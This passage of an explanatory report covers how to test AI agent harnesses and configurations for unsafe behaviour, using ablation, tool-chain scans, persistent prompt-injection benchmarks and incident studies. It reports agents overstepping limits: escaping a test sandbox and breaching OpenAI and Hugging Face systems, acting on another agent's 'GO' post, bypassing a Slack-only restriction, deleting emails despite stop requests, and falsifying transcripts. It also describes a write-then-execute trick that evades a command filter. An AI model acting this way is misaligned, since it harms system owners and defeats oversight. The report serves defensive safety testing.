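However, these percentages don't measure how many components a failure needs. Suppose the office agent deletes a folder whenever the tidying skill, the shell and the no-ask instruction are all on, and never otherwise. The failure needs all three components, but the shell seems to have a strong effect of its own, because the agent fails in a quarter of the combinations with the shell on and in none with it off. Each of the other two components also seems to have its own effect, as does each pair. In a full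 factorial experiment, single components would account for 43% of the variation, pairs for another 43%, and the three-way interaction for only 14%. A small three-way share therefore doesn't rule out failures that always need three components.

The software researchers used a more direct method and counted the conditions required for each failure. None of the crossed experiments here does this for an agent. The experiments on pairs of skills come closest, but they couldn't have found a failure that requires three or more skills. Feng and colleagues' data show the model and the harness as two factors, but a harness has many components, and GLM's failures in Codex might depend on one of them or on five.

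There is no good evidence either way on whether small combinations of components cause most failures that involve harmful actions. A tester could start to collect some by taking a configuration that fails, switching off one component at a time, and checking whether the failure stops. Suppose the office agent fails in half of its runs with all ten components on. If a component is irrelevant to the failure, five runs without it give at least a 95% chance of seeing the failure again, so testing all ten takes 50 runs. If the agent fails in only 5% of runs, each component needs 59 runs, or 590 in total.

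If the failure still occurs after a component is removed, the tester should leave that component out while testing the others. Suppose the agent can delete the folder through either the shell or the file tool. If the tester restores one tool before removing the other, the failure occurs both times, and both tools look irrelevant.

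## Searches for untested combinations

A tester can switch off components one at a time only after finding a configuration that fails. Testers can look for one with covering arrays or random draws, which spread the tests evenly. Alternatively, they can search by using knowledge of the tools, their code or past failures to guess which combinations are dangerous, and testing those first.

### Requests that a benchmark missed

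In *Who Tests the Testers?*, Chen, Yan and colleagues (2026) use a language model to guess which combinations of tool calls might be unsafe. Their program, SafeAudit, gives the model a description of an agent's tools and asks for 25 unsafe patterns, each a sequence of usually three to five tool calls with a point where it goes wrong. In one example, a user asks the agent to forward the quarterly accounts to the "billing head". The agent's contact search returns two people with that title, one of them an outside contractor, and the agent sends the accounts to the contractor because that entry comes first. The model then turns each pattern into 20 concrete requests, for a total of 500, varying the user's job and how much the user leaves to the agent.

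The harder step is deciding whether an existing benchmark had already covered a failure. Two requests can look different and exploit the same weakness, so SafeAudit doesn't compare their wording. It uses a test that Chen and colleagues call rule resistance:

1. For each case in the benchmark, a model writes a rule, starting with "MUST" or "MUST NOT", that would prevent the failure.
2. A program selects a small set of rules that makes the agent safe on the benchmark's own cases, and a person removes duplicates. This leaves between 7 and 20 rules per environment, such as an email account or a bank.
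3. The agent attempts the new requests with the first rule in its system prompt. A judge model removes the requests that the agent now handles safely, and the rest go on to the next rule.
4. The uncovered rate is the share of the 500 requests that are still unsafe after the last rule.

Chen and colleagues applied this to three benchmarks with four environments each, using three small, older models. They report that more than 20% of the unsafe behavior was uncovered. Their published rates average 46% for Agent-SafetyBench, 35% for ToolSafety and 13% for AgentHarm, or 31% overall. The claim of more than 20% therefore holds on average but not for AgentHarm, where all twelve rates were below 20%.

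### What "coverage" means here

The 31% uncovered rate is a share of the requests that SafeAudit generated, not of all unsafe behavior. SafeAudit also instructs the model to discard patterns that simple rules would block. The rate for the same benchmarks varies with the generator. With 500 requests each, an earlier method called SIRAJ averaged 22%, and a plain request for failure modes averaged 13%. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the space of unsafe interactions is unbounded and don't claim completeness. With a covering array, by contrast, the tester can count every pair of settings in advance.

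The numerator is uncertain too. A request may stay unsafe because the benchmark has no relevant rule, or because the model ignores the rule it was given. On five Agent-SafetyBench environments, the uncovered rate was 7–13% for GPT-5 and 28–46% for Qwen3-32B. Both models were tested on the same benchmark cases, so much of the gap must come from the models. Chen and colleagues partly attribute GPT-5's low rate to its skill at applying rules to new cases.

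Randomness has the opposite effect on the rate. Suppose an agent fails on a request in 90% of runs and the rules have no effect. The chance that it fails in all twelve rounds, one for each rule, is 0.9¹² = 28%. SafeAudit would usually mark this request as covered, just because the agent had twelve chances to get it right.

The uncovered rate also rose as the researchers increased the number of requests from 10 to 100, then levelled off. They interpret this as coverage gradually broadening. But the rate is a proportion, so if the requests came in random order, its expected value would be the same for 10 requests as for 100. A count of distinct failure patterns would be more useful. If 40 of 500 requests each revealed a pattern that no other request did, the chance that the next request reveals a new one is about 40/500, or 8%. This estimate applies only to the kinds of request that the generator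 tends to write.

A separate analysis comes closer to a known total of possible combinations. It classifies each failure by five ways an error can enter (such as ambiguity or outdated information) and four points where it can occur, giving a grid of 20 cells. A tester could report exactly how many cells a benchmark fills. But Chen and colleagues also add a free-text label for the situation, and the number of possible labels is unlimited. By this stricter standard, they describe about 11% of the patterns as new.

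SafeAudit varies the request and the sequence of tool calls but keeps the tools in each environment fixed. To search over configurations, a tester would have to run it separately for each tool set, for example with and without the shell.

### Following data from one tool to another

Static analysis examines a program's code without running it. It suits tools because their code is fixed, unlike the model's choices. Many agents get their tools from programs called MCP servers, which each offer a set of tools through a common standard, the Model Context Protocol (MCP).

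Suppose a server has one tool that writes text to a file and another that runs commands. The second tool rejects any command containing a forbidden word, such as the one for deleting files. An attacker can have the first tool write the forbidden command into a file and then tell the second tool to run that file. The second tool checks only the file's name, not its contents, so it runs the forbidden command. Each tool works as its developer intended. Neither tool's code calls the other, so ordinary code analysis finds no connection between them.

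In *Agent Smith in Action*, Zha, Li and colleagues (2026) built a program to find such chains. It locates each tool's code, and a language model lists where untrusted data can enter and which dangerous operations the tool performs. For every ordered pair of tools on a server, the model then judges whether the first could supply something the second uses, or make the second possible. The program builds a graph of these links and searches it for paths of up to four tools that lead from untrusted input to a dangerous operation.

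Judging tools in pairs keeps the search affordable. A server with 22 tools has 462 ordered pairs but more than 185,000 possible sequences of two to four different tools. At the published rate per pair, judging all 462 costs about 19 cents. This method assumes that the model can recognize every link in a dangerous chain by looking at only two tools at a time.

The researchers scanned 10,121 servers with 90,200 tools and got 27,123 reports of flaws, of which 8,422 involved a chain. To see how many were real, they sampled 100 servers and tried to reproduce all 150 reports from them on an isolated computer.

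| Reports in the sample | Number | Confirmed |
|---|---|---|
| Single tool | 130 | 105 |
| Chain of tools | 20 | 19 |
| All | 150 | 124 |

Some of the remaining 26 reports (17.3%) failed only because a login or an outside service was missing, so 17.3% is an upper limit on the share of false alarms in this sample. It is a share of reports, whereas a false-positive rate in the strict sense is the share of safe tools that the program wrongly flags.

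Zha and colleagues then used the last tool of each of the 19 confirmed chains alone, from the same starting state, and the harm never occurred. This is good evidence that the combination mattered, and few of the experiments on agents have such a clean control. However, the 19 chains come from only nine servers, and none of the 20 chain reports came from a server with 50 or more tools. Such servers account for 31% of the chain reports in the full scan, so the 95% confirmation rate may not hold for them.

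The program also misses real chains, partly because its filters discard weakly supported reports. Without the filters, it produced 519 reports instead of 150, and the researchers confirmed 27 chains instead of 19. The normal version therefore missed at least 8 of 27, or 30%, and nobody knows how many both versions missed. The program also looks only for chains within one server, whereas an agent may use several.

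A confirmed chain shows that harm is possible, because an analyst called the tools in the order needed to cause it. Like the scan of skill pairs, it doesn't show how often an agent would do the same.

### An earlier count of risky tools

*Parasites in the Toolchain* (Zhao, Hou and colleagues, 2025) examined 12,230 tools on 1,360 servers for three abilities that a data thief could combine: reading text from outside, reading private data, and sending data out. Based on the tools' descriptions, a language model and human reviewers marked 5,666 as potentially risky. The researchers confirmed 1,062 of these by running them, or 8.7% of all the tools examined.

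The paper's tool counts add up, but its server counts are slightly off. It reports 370 servers (27.2%) with a risky tool, but its subgroups add up to 368. A bigger uncertainty is that about 30% of the servers needed accounts that the researchers couldn't easily get, so some unconfirmed tools may be just as risky.

These percentages count the parts of possible attack chains, not chains shown to work. The confirmed tools form about 38 million possible combinations of one tool that reads outside content, one that reads private data and one that sends data out. Zhao and colleagues built ten of these chains and ran each ten times with an attacker's instructions hidden in a web page or email. Nine chains leaked data at least once, which is the result they emphasize, but only 36 of the 100 runs leaked data. The chain that never leaked data combined three tools with unrelated purposes.

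The model mattered more than the tools. With one fixed chain, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 leaked nothing in 75 runs each, while Gemini 2.5 Flash leaked data in 53 of 75. The researchers say that a model behaves similarly in different harnesses, but in their results GPT-4.1 leaked data in 9 of 15 runs in Codex and in none of 30 runs in two other harnesses. A scan of the tools alone would give all these agents the same rating.

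### Following unsafe text through a harness

A third kind of search starts from the places where a harness stores text. *HarnessSafe* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) contains 328 cases in which an attacker's text enters during one task and causes harm in a later, otherwise harmless one. Between the two tasks, the text is stored in memory, a skill, a tool's stored data, a skill written from memory, a helper agent's output, a session summary or a shared file. For example, a tool returns a hidden instruction, the harness saves it in a project file, and the agent obeys it weeks later while deploying a program.

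Fixed checks record how far each attack gets, from no contact with the text to confirmed harm. The researchers ran each case once, with approval requests switched off wherever the harness allowed it. The table gives the share of scored cases that ended in harm.

| Harness | Model | Cases scored, of 328 | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 316 | 1.3% |
| Codex | GPT-5.6-Sol | 328 | 4.0% |
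| OpenClaw | GPT-5.6-Sol | 327 | 5.2% |
| Kimi Code | Kimi K3 | 202 | 8.9% |
| OpenCode | Qwen 3.7 Plus | 258 | 10.1% |
| Hermes Agent | Kimi K3 | 296 | 10.8% |
| Gemini CLI | Gemini 3.5 Flash | 328 | 13.4% |
| Claude Code | GPT-5.6-Sol | 313 | 16.9% |

GPT-5.6-Sol did harm about four times as often in Claude Code as in Codex. The 328 cases are variants of 79 designs, so they provide less evidence than 328 independent cases would, but the 13-point gap is still unlikely to be due to chance.

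The low harm rates don't show how close an attack came. In 144 of the 316 cases with Claude Sonnet 4.6, the attacker's text survived and the agent read it again in the later task, but didn't attempt anything unsafe. Zhang and colleagues therefore also calculate a score that rewards stopping an attack early. Codex scores highest, with 62.3 out of 100 against 58.7 for Claude Code with Sonnet, even though Codex let through three times as much harm, so which agent looks safest depends on how much weight a buyer gives to near misses.

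Some harnesses can't run every case. Kimi Code, for instance, lacks the kind of helper agents that some cases require. The researchers leave such cases out of the score rather than count them as safe. Counting Kimi Code's 126 missing cases as safe would have lowered its harm rate from 8.9% to 5.5%. The exclusions mean that the scored cases differ between harnesses, so the rates are not strictly comparable. A missing feature does close off one route for an attacker, though it doesn't show how the model would have behaved.

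HarnessSafe also includes the kind of removal test that the crossed experiments lacked. In 279 cases with Claude Haiku 4.5, the full attack caused harm in 72. Replacing the attacker's text with harmless text reduced that number to 1, preventing the text from surviving reduced it to 7, deleting the text just before the later task reduced it to 5, and replacing the later task reduced it to 0. These failures needed several conditions at once, but the researchers designed them that way, so the result doesn't show how many conditions a typical failure needs.

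### Testing each layer alone

The opposite approach is to test an agent's parts separately. Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026) do this in *Layer-Isolated Evaluation* for an agent that takes food and drink orders. They divide its software into layers, such as the part that recognizes product names and the part that decides when to escalate a request, and give each layer its own small group of tests. None of the 238 tests calls the language model. The 225 that check single layers run in 2.4 seconds, while one conversation with the live agent typically takes 73 seconds.

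To see whether the tests locate faults, the researchers broke seven layers one at a time. Disabling the filter for off-topic requests, for example, made four tests fail, which lowered the overall pass rate by 1.7 points (4 of 238) and the pass rate of the filter's own group of tests by 36 points (4 of 11). For six of the seven faults, the overall rate fell by 1.7 to 5.9 points and the rate for the broken layer's group fell by 25 to 91 points. The seventh fault, in the product-name layer, affected nine groups because many other layers depend on that layer.

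Zhang and colleagues argue that ordinary noise in an overall score can hide such faults. Their own tests don't have this problem, because every test passed beforehand and the results don't vary. The argument applies better to tests with a live model, where a drop of 2 points could easily be chance.

This method can't find the chain that writes a file and then runs it. One test checks that the writing tool writes the text, and another checks that the command tool rejects a forbidden command. Both tests pass, so both groups stay at 100%. The method also doesn't test the model's choices. Four groups, including tool selection and memory, contain no tests. The software reports them as "uncovered" rather than 100%, for much the same reason that HarnessSafe leaves out unsupported cases. Layer tests are practical to run after every change, but other tests are needed to find failures between layers.

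### When searching beats even coverage

None of these studies compared its search with a covering array or with random draws. The best direct comparison is still Wan and Wang's test on image questions, where a test order learned from other models' failures beat pairwise arrays. For agents, a calculation shows how good the guesses have to be.

Suppose the office agent fails in 5% of runs when a certain set of components is on. A tester who has guessed that set needs 59 runs for a 95% chance of seeing the failure. Drawing components at random takes more runs, but it tests every possible set at the same time.

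| Components needed | Random draws needed | Guesses testable in the same number of runs | Possible sets among ten components |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 239 | 4 | 45 |
| 3 | 478 | 8 | 120 |
| 4 | 958 | 16 | 210 |
| 5 | 1,916 | 32 | 252 |

When three components cause the failure, the search takes fewer runs than random draws only if the right set is among the tester's first eight guesses. If a static scan flags 20 chains, checking them all would take 1,180 runs, more than twice as many as random draws. The search's advantage grows as failures involve more components, because each additional component doubles the number of random draws needed. The advantage is largest when a failure also needs a particular loading order or note in memory, which random draws might never produce.

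Random draws also tell the tester more than a search does when no failures occur. By the rule of three, 300 random draws without a failure put the average failure rate below about 1%. After 300 searched runs without a failure, the tester knows only that the search guessed wrong or that failures are rare. A search that finds failures doesn't give a rate either. If 30 of 500 requests chosen for their danger cause harm, that 6% has no fixed relation to the rate of harm users will experience.

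A tester with 600 runs could therefore use 300 on random draws and 60 on each of the five most suspicious combinations. Those five could come from a static scan, a model's suggestions or a record of a real incident. The tester needs to report the two sets of results separately, because pooling them would mix a measured rate with results from hand-picked cases.

The tester can also estimate some of what a search misses by planting combinations known to be dangerous, as Zha and colleagues suggest for tool chains. If the search finds seven of ten planted combinations, it probably misses a substantial share of similar ones. It could still miss every danger of a kind that nobody planted.

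## What deployed systems and real incidents show

Some dangerous combinations are found only when people use a product, because no tester thought to try them. A few developers have published detailed accounts of such failures. In the most useful ones, the developer removed parts of the configuration and found which part mattered.

### A length limit that passed its tests

In spring 2026, users complained that Claude Code had become worse at programming. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* attributes the complaints to three separate changes.

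| Change | In force (2026) | Sessions affected |
|---|---|---|
| Less reasoning by default | 4 March to 7 April | Those on the default setting |
| Deletion of earlier reasoning | 26 March to 10 April | Those that had been idle for over an hour |
| Limit on the length of replies | 16 to 20 April | Those with the new system prompt |

The changes affected different users at different times, so the result looked like a general, inconsistent decline. Anthropic found this hard to distinguish from the usual variation in feedback, and at first neither its tests nor its staff's use reproduced the problems.

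The length limit capped the model at 25 words between tool calls and 100 in its final answer, unless the task needed more. Anthropic tested it for several weeks, saw no decline and released it. After the complaints, the company used a broader set of tests to measure the effect of removing individual lines from the system prompt, a procedure called ablation. One of those tests showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. Anthropic withdrew the limit four days after releasing it.

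A drop of that size is easy to miss. Suppose an agent completes 70% of its tasks without the line and 67% with it. If a tester runs 500 tasks under each prompt, the standard error of the difference is about 2.9 points, so a 3-point drop could easily be noise. To have an 80% chance of detecting it, the tester needs about 3,800 runs under each prompt, or somewhat fewer if both prompts get the same tasks.

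Ablation also produces false alarms. Testing 50 lines with ten tests each makes 500 comparisons, and at the usual two-sided 5% significance level, about 12 would show a drop by chance. Anthropic doesn't give the number of lines or runs, but it found the drop in two models. That is much better evidence than a drop in one, because chance alone would produce a drop in both models in only about 0.3 of 500 comparisons.

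Anthropic writes that the line hurt coding quality "in combination with other prompt changes". Removing the line from the finished prompt measures its effect only when the other changes are present. To show that the combination mattered, Anthropic would also have to add the line to the old prompt and see whether the score fell there too. It may have done so, but it published no such comparison.

### A bug that other experiments hid

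A programming error deleted the earlier reasoning. Claude Code normally keeps the model's reasoning in the context, so that the reasons for an edit are available later. To save money when a user returned to an old session, Anthropic meant to clear the old reasoning once, after an hour without activity. Instead, the harness cleared it at every turn for the rest of the session. The agent kept working with less and less record of why it had chosen its earlier steps, and users saw it repeat itself and make odd tool choices.

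The faulty code passed human and automated reviews, several kinds of software test, and use by Anthropic's own staff. Two unrelated experiments made the bug hard to reproduce. One changed how Anthropic's internal servers queued messages. The other changed how the program displayed reasoning, which suppressed the bug in most command-line sessions, even in the version customers had. Finding and confirming the cause took more than a week.

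A covering array might have caught this failure. Suppose either experiment was enough to hide the bug, so that it appeared only in sessions that had been idle and had both experiments switched off. For three on/off settings, there are two pairwise arrays with four tests, only one of which includes the failing combination. Testing at strength three would include it, because that means running all eight combinations. But no array would have helped a tester who hadn't thought of idle time as a setting.

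A test that compared the text the model received with the text it should have received could have found the bug in a single idle session, because the harness deleted the reasoning every time. Forgetful behavior is a less reliable sign of the bug because it varies from run to run.

These were failures of quality, and Anthropic's account describes no unsafe actions, but the same mechanisms could cause a safety failure. The office agent might reason early in a session that a folder must be kept because it belongs to a client in a lawsuit, then lose that reasoning while the user is at lunch. Its "be brief" instruction resembles the length limit and could leave the model less room to warn the user before deleting something.

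A safety failure would probably be harder to detect than a decline in a programming tool's quality, which thousands of programmers notice, because an unsafe action may be rare and leave no visible trace. If a new prompt line doubled the rate of unapproved deletions from 1% to 2% of runs, a tester would need about 2,300 runs under each prompt for an 80% chance of detecting the change.

Anthropic now plans to run a broad set of tests on each model for every change to the system prompt, continue the ablations, and release risky changes gradually. It also wants more of its staff to use the exact version customers have.

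### Three lines in Grok's instructions

Ablation also helped explain a failure that did harm people. In July 2025, Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI runs on the social network X, posted antisemitic remarks and praised Hitler. In a statement quoted in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025), xAI blamed a software update that unexpectedly added outdated instructions to Grok's context. The update was live for 16 hours. Testing the instructions xAI meant to use would not have revealed the problem, because the harmful ones weren't among them.

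xAI says it ran "multiple ablations and experiments" and identified three lines as responsible. One told Grok that it was not afraid to offend people who are politically correct. Another told it to understand the tone, context and language of a post and reflect them in its reply. The third told it to answer like a human and keep the reply engaging.

The second and third lines look like ordinary style advice, and they probably are when the post is friendly. According to xAI, they led Grok to put staying consistent with a thread ahead of its core values, so it reinforced hate speech that users had already posted there. The failure therefore depended on the posts as well as the instructions, and a tester who tried the same lines on questions about the weather might have found nothing wrong.

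xAI published no failure rates, so it isn't clear whether Grok needed all three lines to fail or whether one was enough. If one was enough, removing them one at a time would have changed nothing, as with an office agent that can delete a folder through either of two tools. Testing all eight combinations of the lines, on both hateful and ordinary threads, would answer the question with 16 conditions.

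xAI had changed another instruction that week. Czopek (2025) reports in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* that over the 4 July weekend xAI told Grok not to shy away from "politically incorrect" claims. If that instruction was still in force during the ablations, they show only the effect of the three lines when combined with it.

The incident then became part of the material that Grok could find online. Willison (2025) quotes a second xAI statement from the following week, about the newer model Grok 4. When users asked for its surname, it had none, so it searched the web and found a viral meme about the earlier posts, in which Grok had called itself "MechaHitler". A test with the same question, model and instructions might have passed a week earlier.

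### Test conditions and product conditions

The most serious incident happened in July 2026, while OpenAI was testing how well its models could break into software. The agents left their test environment and compromised some of OpenAI's own systems and some belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. In its technical report, OpenAI blames a rare "confluence" of three conditions: impossible tasks, models that kept working for a very long time, and messages from other agents that drew them away from their goals.

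The evidence for the first condition is strong. No OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and these made up 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed on an unauthorized message board. An unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up there as a solved one. Agents with larger reasoning budgets also used the message board more often. But agents work longest on tasks they can't solve, so the effects of difficulty and working time are hard to separate.

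Messages from other agents could change what an agent did next. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes an agent that hesitated because its next step seemed unauthorized, then went ahead when another agent posted "GO" on a shared board. Other agents read the same board and refused to take part.

OpenAI's explanation is plausible, but it is based on reading records rather than on an experiment. Researchers could test it by running agents in a properly isolated environment under every combination of three conditions: solvable or impossible tasks, short or long runs, and messages present or absent. If the failures required all three conditions together, they should be common in one of the eight combinations and rare in the other seven.

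After the incident, OpenAI wrote a new test and found that such break-ins could be more than a hundred times rarer under its production harness and system prompt. This result doesn't justify dividing other failure rates by 100, and Gertler and colleagues also caution that it doesn't establish a general multiplier.

The figure is preliminary and comes from one test, which OpenAI designed around one kind of failure. OpenAI writes that the rate "can" drop this much, so the figure may be the best result rather than the average. The baseline used a short, generic research prompt, whereas the production prompt encourages the model to stay within bounds. That encouragement should help against this failure, but it might do nothing to stop an agent from copying one client's details into another's letter. OpenAI also describes the harness as ChatGPT's in one part of its technical report and as Codex's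 in another.

Safety also varies between commercial products that run the same model. In the HarnessSafe tests, GPT-5.6-Sol did harm about four times as often in Claude Code as in Codex.

The number of runs also matters, and OpenAI doesn't give it. If 20% of runs failed under the research prompt, a hundredfold drop would bring the rate to 0.2%. By the rule of three, a tester would need about 1,500 runs without a failure to show that the rate was that low.

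In this case the test conditions were less safe than the product, because OpenAI had left out safeguards in order to measure what the models could do. The test therefore probably overstated the risk to customers while putting everyone else at real risk.

An agent that behaves safely in a test can also fail in real use. Summer Yue, who directs alignment work at Meta, asked an OpenClaw agent to suggest which emails to delete and to do nothing until told. According to Yue, whose account Willison quotes, this had worked well on a small practice inbox. Her real inbox was so large that the harness had to summarize the conversation, and the summary left out the instruction to wait. The agent began deleting emails and ignored several messages telling it to stop.

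Even here the cause is uncertain. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* reports that Yue had earlier deleted every "be proactive" line she could find in the agent's instruction files and wasn't sure she had found them all. A missing instruction, a leftover "be proactive" line, or both could have led the agent to delete the emails.

### Tests built from incidents

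Developers can turn a known failure into a test. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how the company did this for a model that works alone for long periods. During limited internal use, the model did things that existing tests had not revealed. In one case, the user told it to post results only to Slack, an office messaging service, but the task's instructions were to publish them on the programming site GitHub. The model followed the task's instructions and got around a restriction in order to publish.

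Earlier models had behaved safely under the same restriction only because they gave up, so their results couldn't be used to predict how a model that kept trying for an hour would behave.

OpenAI paused access, wrote new tests based on the failures, and used them to improve the model and its monitoring. It reports that better results on these tests led to safer behavior in actual use, but gives no figures.

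A test that repeats one incident exactly may be too narrow. For Yue's case, a tester could vary three things: the size of the inbox, whether the instruction is in the user's message or a rule file, and whether the agent also has a "be proactive" line. With two values for each, there are eight configurations, and four are enough for pairwise coverage. Running all eight would also help show which of the two suspected causes matters.

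OpenAI also reconstructed a small set of work environments in which the model had misbehaved and ran the model in them again with the new safeguards. The safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions than before, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be low-severity.

OpenAI notes that a replay doesn't always reproduce the failure, because the model acts partly at random and the reconstruction is imperfect. If each failure recurs in 30% of replays, a tester who replays 20 incidents once each with a useless safeguard will see about 14 pass. The tester should therefore also run the same replays without the safeguard or, as OpenAI did, count how many unwanted actions occur and how many of those the safeguard catches. At a 30% recurrence rate, nine replays of an incident give about a 95% chance of seeing the failure at least once.

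Holding back some incidents while designing the safeguard would also help. Otherwise, the replays may show only that it works on the cases its designers had in mind.

Replaying ordinary use predicts how common failures will be better than replaying known failures does. Williams and colleagues compared a random sample of past ChatGPT conversations with difficult prompts that had made earlier models misbehave. In 13 cases, the rate of a kind of forbidden content later changed by at least half. The random sample correctly predicted whether the rate would rise or fall in 12 of these cases, and the difficult prompts did so in 7. Thirteen cases are few, but the difficult prompts did barely better than guessing, which would get about half right.

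Another advantage of ordinary conversations is that they don't look like tests. When the researchers asked GPT-5.2 to classify records of its own runs, it labeled at least 98.9% of those from standard tests as tests, compared with 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of replayed ones. A test based on an incident may look artificial to the model, which could then behave better than it did in the incident.

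Because testers outside OpenAI don't have its private conversations, Williams and colleagues repeated the exercise with WildChat, a public collection of chats from 2023 and 2024. Predictions from WildChat were off by an average factor of 2.4, compared with 1.75 for predictions from recent private data. No similar comparison exists for agents with tools.

### Recording the configuration of each run

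Replaying a run requires knowing what was in force when it failed. Gertler and colleagues propose five records:

1. what the developer shipped;
2. which parts may change, and on whose authority;
3. the configuration when a run starts;
4. each material change during the run;
5. the configuration and outcome when the run ends.

A change is material if it alters one of the eight harness components, the model, or the ability to keep and reverse changes. For each material change, the record should give the old and new values, who or what requested it, whether anyone authorized it, how long it lasted, and whether anyone reversed it. Claude Code doesn't produce these records, but an investigator could reconstruct some of them from its logs.

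Such records would have helped with the incidents above but might not have been enough. The table assumes that the harness writes these records from its own settings.

| Incident | What the record would probably contain | What an investigator would also need |
|---|---|---|
| Grok's posts | The outdated instructions | Replies with and without each line |
| Claude Code after a break | "Clear old reasoning once", as intended | The text the model actually received |
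| Yue's inbox | Any leftover "be proactive" line | The summary that replaced the conversation |

In the last two cases, the settings stayed the same while the context changed. A summary that drops an instruction may not count as a material change under the proposal, because the harness followed its usual policy. A safety tester should therefore keep the full text of the context before and after each summary, or at least check whether the user's restrictions are still in the context afterward.

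An agent that can switch off an approval step may also be able to leave that change out of the record. Gertler and colleagues want the record stored where the agent can't edit it and compared with independent observations of the system. They cite an investigation of the OpenAI incident that found about 7% of the transcripts examined were falsified in places, with recorded commands that differed from the ones the agents had run. The falsified parts were small, but they show why a log alone may not be reliable evidence.

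*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* recommends more broadly that developers and the firms that use agents keep activity logs, system documentation and information about the tools, and give them to investigators on request.

### Rates and unnoticed failures

Even a complete record of known incidents would not show how often failures happen. Suppose 900 firms use an office agent with the no-ask instruction on and 100 use it with the instruction off. If ten firms in the first group and two in the second report that the agent deleted files, most of the reports come from firms using the instruction, but a smaller share of those firms report a deletion (1.1%, compared with 2% of the others). Those shares still don't isolate the instruction's effect, since firms that leave it off may give their agents riskier work.

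People also report only what they notice. Yue saw the agent deleting emails and tried to stop it, but a user sees nothing to report when an agent quietly reads a private file. Noticing a problem may not be enough. A team at OpenAI saw agents using the message board in late May 2026, but the leaders who handled a related outage in July didn't know how significant it was.

Comparing the results of two independent methods of finding unsafe runs can roughly show how many both missed. Suppose users report 20 unsafe runs, a search of the logs finds 30, and 10 are on both lists. The search found half of the runs that users reported, so if it also found half of all unsafe runs, there are about 60. The two lists contain 40 different runs, so about 20 remain undiscovered. This estimate is too low if both methods tend to find the same obvious failures.

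Searching every run gives a firmer count. After OpenAI disclosed its incident, Anthropic reviewed its own cybersecurity tests. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that Claude models had gained unauthorized access to the real systems of three organizations. This happened in six of 141,006 runs, the earliest in April (quoted in Willison, 2026). According to Security Affairs' *Anthropic Finds Claude Breached Real Companies During Security Evaluations*, the agents had internet access because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and the firm that ran the tests. Neither company knew until the review in late July.

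Six runs out of 141,006 is about one in 23,500, averaged over every configuration in the review. If only a tenth of the runs had internet access, the rate among those would be about one in 2,350. To calculate the actual rate for connected runs, Anthropic would have to know which runs really had access, and a record of the intended settings would have given the wrong answer.
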